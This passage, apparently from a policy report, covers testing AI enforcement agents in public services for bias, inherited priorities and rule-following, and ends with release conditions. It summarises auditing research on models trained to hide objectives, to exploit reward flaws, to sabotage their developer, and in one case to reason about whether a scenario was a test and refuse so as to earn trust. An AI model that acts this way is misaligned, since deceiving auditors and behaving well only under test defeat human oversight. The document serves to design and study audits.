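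The method misses any proxy the tester does not list. Barach applied it to the COMPAS data and treated the number of earlier offences on file as a legitimate feature, so the test could not detect the influence of past policing through that number. An enforcement agency should add pairs that differ only in enforcement history. For example, one copy of a claim could mention an earlier investigation that found nothing wrong, and the other could leave it out. Testers should also vary how the claimant writes, because dialect strongly affects language models.

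### Changing the rule

An agent that has learned an old practice may keep following it after the agency changes its instructions. To check for this, testers need files on which the old and new rules give different answers. For example, they could use 100 files in which the claimant did not answer a letter and there is no other evidence of fraud. Under the old rule, this counted as fraud, but the new rule requires a second letter. The invented figures below show how often each system finds fraud in these files.

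| Instruction | Agent fine-tuned on old files | Same model without fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Old rule | 96 | 94 |
| New rule | 22 | 4 |
| No rule about unanswered letters | 71 | 15 |

The fine-tuned agent mostly follows the new rule but applies the old one in 22 files. The model without fine-tuning makes the same mistake in 4, so the other 18 errors probably come from training on old cases. The last row shows that when the written rules don't cover a case, the fine-tuned agent usually does what officials used to do. This matters because written rules never cover every situation.

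Testers can change a priority in the same way. They could let the agent choose 50 of 1,000 files to open, first telling it to look for overpayments and then telling it to look for people who are owed money. If it opens nearly the same 50 both times, it is probably ignoring the instruction, unless the same files contain both kinds of error.

An agent can also obey instructions superficially. *Read and Ignore* (2026) tested agents in public-service scenarios and found that those given discretion read the files but did not act, while those given instructions acted without reading them. This result is tentative because the measure of reading rests on only two files, but it is still a good reason to log which documents an agent opens before it reaches a conclusion. An agent that follows a rule in a short test may also stop following it after several hundred files, so testers should repeat some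 of these cases late in a long run.

### A simulated caseload with planted violations

In a simulated caseload, testers write the files themselves, so they know where every violation is. They can plant the same violations in the files of two groups, which means that any gap in how the agent treats the groups cannot come from a difference in the groups' behaviour. Suppose each group has 1,000 files, 150 of which contain a violation, and the agent decides which to open.

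| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Files opened | 180 | 90 |
| Violations found | 54 | 27 |
| Precision (hit rate) | 54 / 180 = 30% | 27 / 90 = 30% |
| Compliant people investigated | 126 | 63 |
| False positive rate | 126 / 850 = 14.8% | 63 / 850 = 7.4% |
| Violations missed | 96 / 150 = 64% | 123 / 150 = 82% |

The hit rate is the same in both groups, so an agency that compares only hit rates would pass this agent. But a compliant person in group A is twice as likely to be investigated as one in group B, and violators in group B are more likely to be missed. A new model trained on these results would inherit the gap if the agency counted unopened files as compliant.

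Chance is very unlikely to explain gaps this large with 150 violations per group, but with only 15 per group it could easily produce miss rates as different as 64 and 82 percent.

The caseload should also contain compliant people who resemble those the agency has suspected in the past, people who are owed money, and violations the agency has rarely looked for. Some simulated claimants should reply late, send the wrong document or not reply at all. Testers can then compare how many documents the agent demands from compliant people in each group and how soon it stops looking for an innocent explanation.

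Agencies also need to check the quality of an agent's work. According to *Read and Ignore*, the main near-term risk from agents in public services is omitted work and documents that contradict the records. An agent that opens a file, sees an underpayment and does nothing has failed, even though it accused nobody. The study describes a European university that chose one of the least productive models to advise on admissions because none of the files that model wrote contradicted the records or consisted of boilerplate. An agency that compared suppliers by the number of cases closed would probably have chosen a different model.

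Planted violations cover only what the testers can imagine. Real fraud may look different, and real claimants are more confusing than invented ones.

### Looking for priorities that nobody listed

All the tests described so far check for something the testers already suspect. AI researchers have studied how well auditors perform when they don't know what to look for, by training an objective into a model and asking people or other AI systems to find it.

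Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the best-known of these experiments in 2025. They trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were rewarded and to conceal this, then asked four teams of people to investigate it. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* gave the same challenge to an AI agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and inspect its internal activity. The data search and the internal tools were key to the agent's success. It tended to fixate on its first idea, but pooling findings from many agents helped.

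Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, tested auditing tools more widely. They trained each of 56 versions of a Llama model to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests, and not to admit it. An AI investigator made ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any guess was right. In the best tool, a second model wrote many varied text openings for the target model to continue.

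In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave an auditor five models and asked it to pick out the three that had been trained to sabotage Anthropic. An automated system had produced about 2,100 test conversations with each model.

| Experiment | Auditor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Four human teams | Three teams found the objective |
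| Anthropic | One AI agent | Found in 13% of attempts |
| Anthropic | Many AI agents with pooled findings | Found in 42% of attempts |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | AI agent with chat only | Found in 35.5% of attempts |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | AI agent with the best tool | Found in 58.0% of attempts |
| Treutlein and colleagues | Automated system alone | Exposed one of three saboteurs |
| Treutlein and colleagues | Automated system and a human reader | Classified all five models correctly |

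The human reader mattered in the last experiment because averages had hidden the evidence. Summaries of individual conversations usually described the sabotage correctly, but the overall report left it out for two of the three saboteurs. The reader found it within two hours by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. An agency should have someone read whole case histories, including the strangest ones, before it trusts a table of group averages.

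#### Whether an inherited priority would be as easy to find

An inherited priority might be easier to find in some ways, because nobody has trained the agent to conceal it and the agency can use its own history to decide where to look. Sheshadri and colleagues had to train their models not to reveal their behaviour when asked, because otherwise the models often did.

Other differences point the opposite way, and they seem more important. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training on one behaviour may leave clearer traces than a tendency that emerges more diffusely. Thousands of case files would teach many slight preferences at once. The training method also matters. Across all tools, auditors succeeded in 51.3 percent of attempts on the easiest models, which had learned from documents describing the behaviour, and in 22.2 percent on the hardest, which had learned from demonstrations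 and received the stronger training against confessing. Case files are also demonstrations, since they record what officials did and rarely describe the priority behind it.

A failed search is therefore weak reassurance. Suppose an agency thinks there is an even chance that its agent has an unlisted priority, and uses a method that would find one 58 percent of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls to

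0.5 × 0.42 / (0.5 × 0.42 + 0.5) = 0.30

or 30 percent. At the 35.5 percent success rate for chat alone, it falls only to 39 percent. Both figures are probably optimistic, because they come from planted behaviours and allow ten guesses.

#### Agents that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it can tell that a case is invented. One of the saboteurs in the experiment by Treutlein and colleagues received an unauthorised order to release another AI model. Its written reasoning included a hidden goal of sabotage, the question of whether the situation was real or a test, and the idea that refusing might earn it trust. It then refused, so anyone who saw only the action would have recorded good behaviour. The researchers had not trained their saboteurs to evade audits, and they left for future work the study of models that behave well only during tests.

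An agent that merely copies old casework has no obvious reason to hide it, but it could still treat invented files more even-handedly than real ones, for example if developers had trained it on similar fairness tests. Testers can reduce this risk by using real closed files with the identifying details changed, and by including untidy conditions such as half-empty files and days with no new cases. *Read and Ignore* warns that good behaviour in a scenario full of content does not show how an agent will behave when it has little to work with. The best check is to compare the test results with the agent's first live cases. A large gap would mean that the test was unrealistic or that the agent had recognised it as a test.

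### The first live cases

Live use should start with a silent trial, in which the agent contacts no one. The agency can then give it a small random share of cases and leave the rest to staff for comparison. Staff should also check a random sample of the files the agent chooses not to open, since the agency would otherwise know only what the agent had found.

GAO advises agencies that use AI against fraud to decide how much drift in the data and the model they will accept, and under what conditions they may expand its use. It also warns against tying pay or budgets to a single fraud measure, because staff may pursue the measure at the expense of the programme. The warning also applies to the people who configure an agent, since a team whose budget depends on cases closed has a reason to let the agent demand documents that few people can supply.

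### Which tests agencies already use

Random checks have the best record, and Britain uses them with its Universal Credit advances model. The US Internal Revenue Service reviews its identity-theft filters and changes or retires those with many false positives, according to the Government Accountability Office.

Covert testing is a precedent for planted cases. Managers submit fabricated invoices with errors and see whether the controls catch them. GAO lists this among methods that managers "have used—or could use", so it may not be common. Covert tests usually check whether fraud gets through. To learn who faces needless checks, an agency would also have to plant cases of compliant people from different groups.

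Researchers and journalists have run most of the paired-file tests. AI companies audit their own models before release, but they look for dangers such as sabotage and are unlikely to notice that an agent asks tenants for more documents than homeowners. Two other tests remain proposals. One changes a rule to expose an old enforcement habit, and the other searches an enforcement agent for priorities nobody listed.

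### Release conditions

As with a pilot, the agency should set the conditions for release in advance and name an independent official who can refuse release. The limits below are examples. If a result is too uncertain to show whether the agent meets a limit, the agency should count it as a failure until it has tested more cases.

| Area | Condition for release |
|---|---|
| Old priorities | Testers dated and signed the list before the first run, and the supplier has stated in writing whether it trained the model on agency decisions |
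| Random checks | In replayed cases, no group's false positive rate or share of missed violations is more than 1.25 times another's |
| Paired files | Changing a personal attribute alters no more decisions or document requests than a paraphrase does, and the changes do not consistently disadvantage one group |
| Changed rules | The agent follows the new rule in at least 98 of 100 files where the old rule gives a different answer |
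| Planted cases | The agent meets the limits for random checks, and reports money owed to claimants as reliably as overpayments |
| Written work | Every factual statement in a sample of 200 case notes matches the file |
| Human reading | Two people have read the 50 most unusual case histories and 50 random ones, and resolved every serious concern |
| Powers | The agent cannot stop a payment, impose a penalty or record a violation without an official's decision, and an unanswered request is never enough evidence |
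| Live start | The agent handles at most 5 percent of cases, drawn by lot, and staff randomly check some of the files it leaves closed |
| Records | The log shows every file opened, document requested and reason for stopping, and marks the resulting data as selected by the agent |
| Changes | A new model, prompt, tool or enforcement rule suspends the release until the agent passes the affected tests again |
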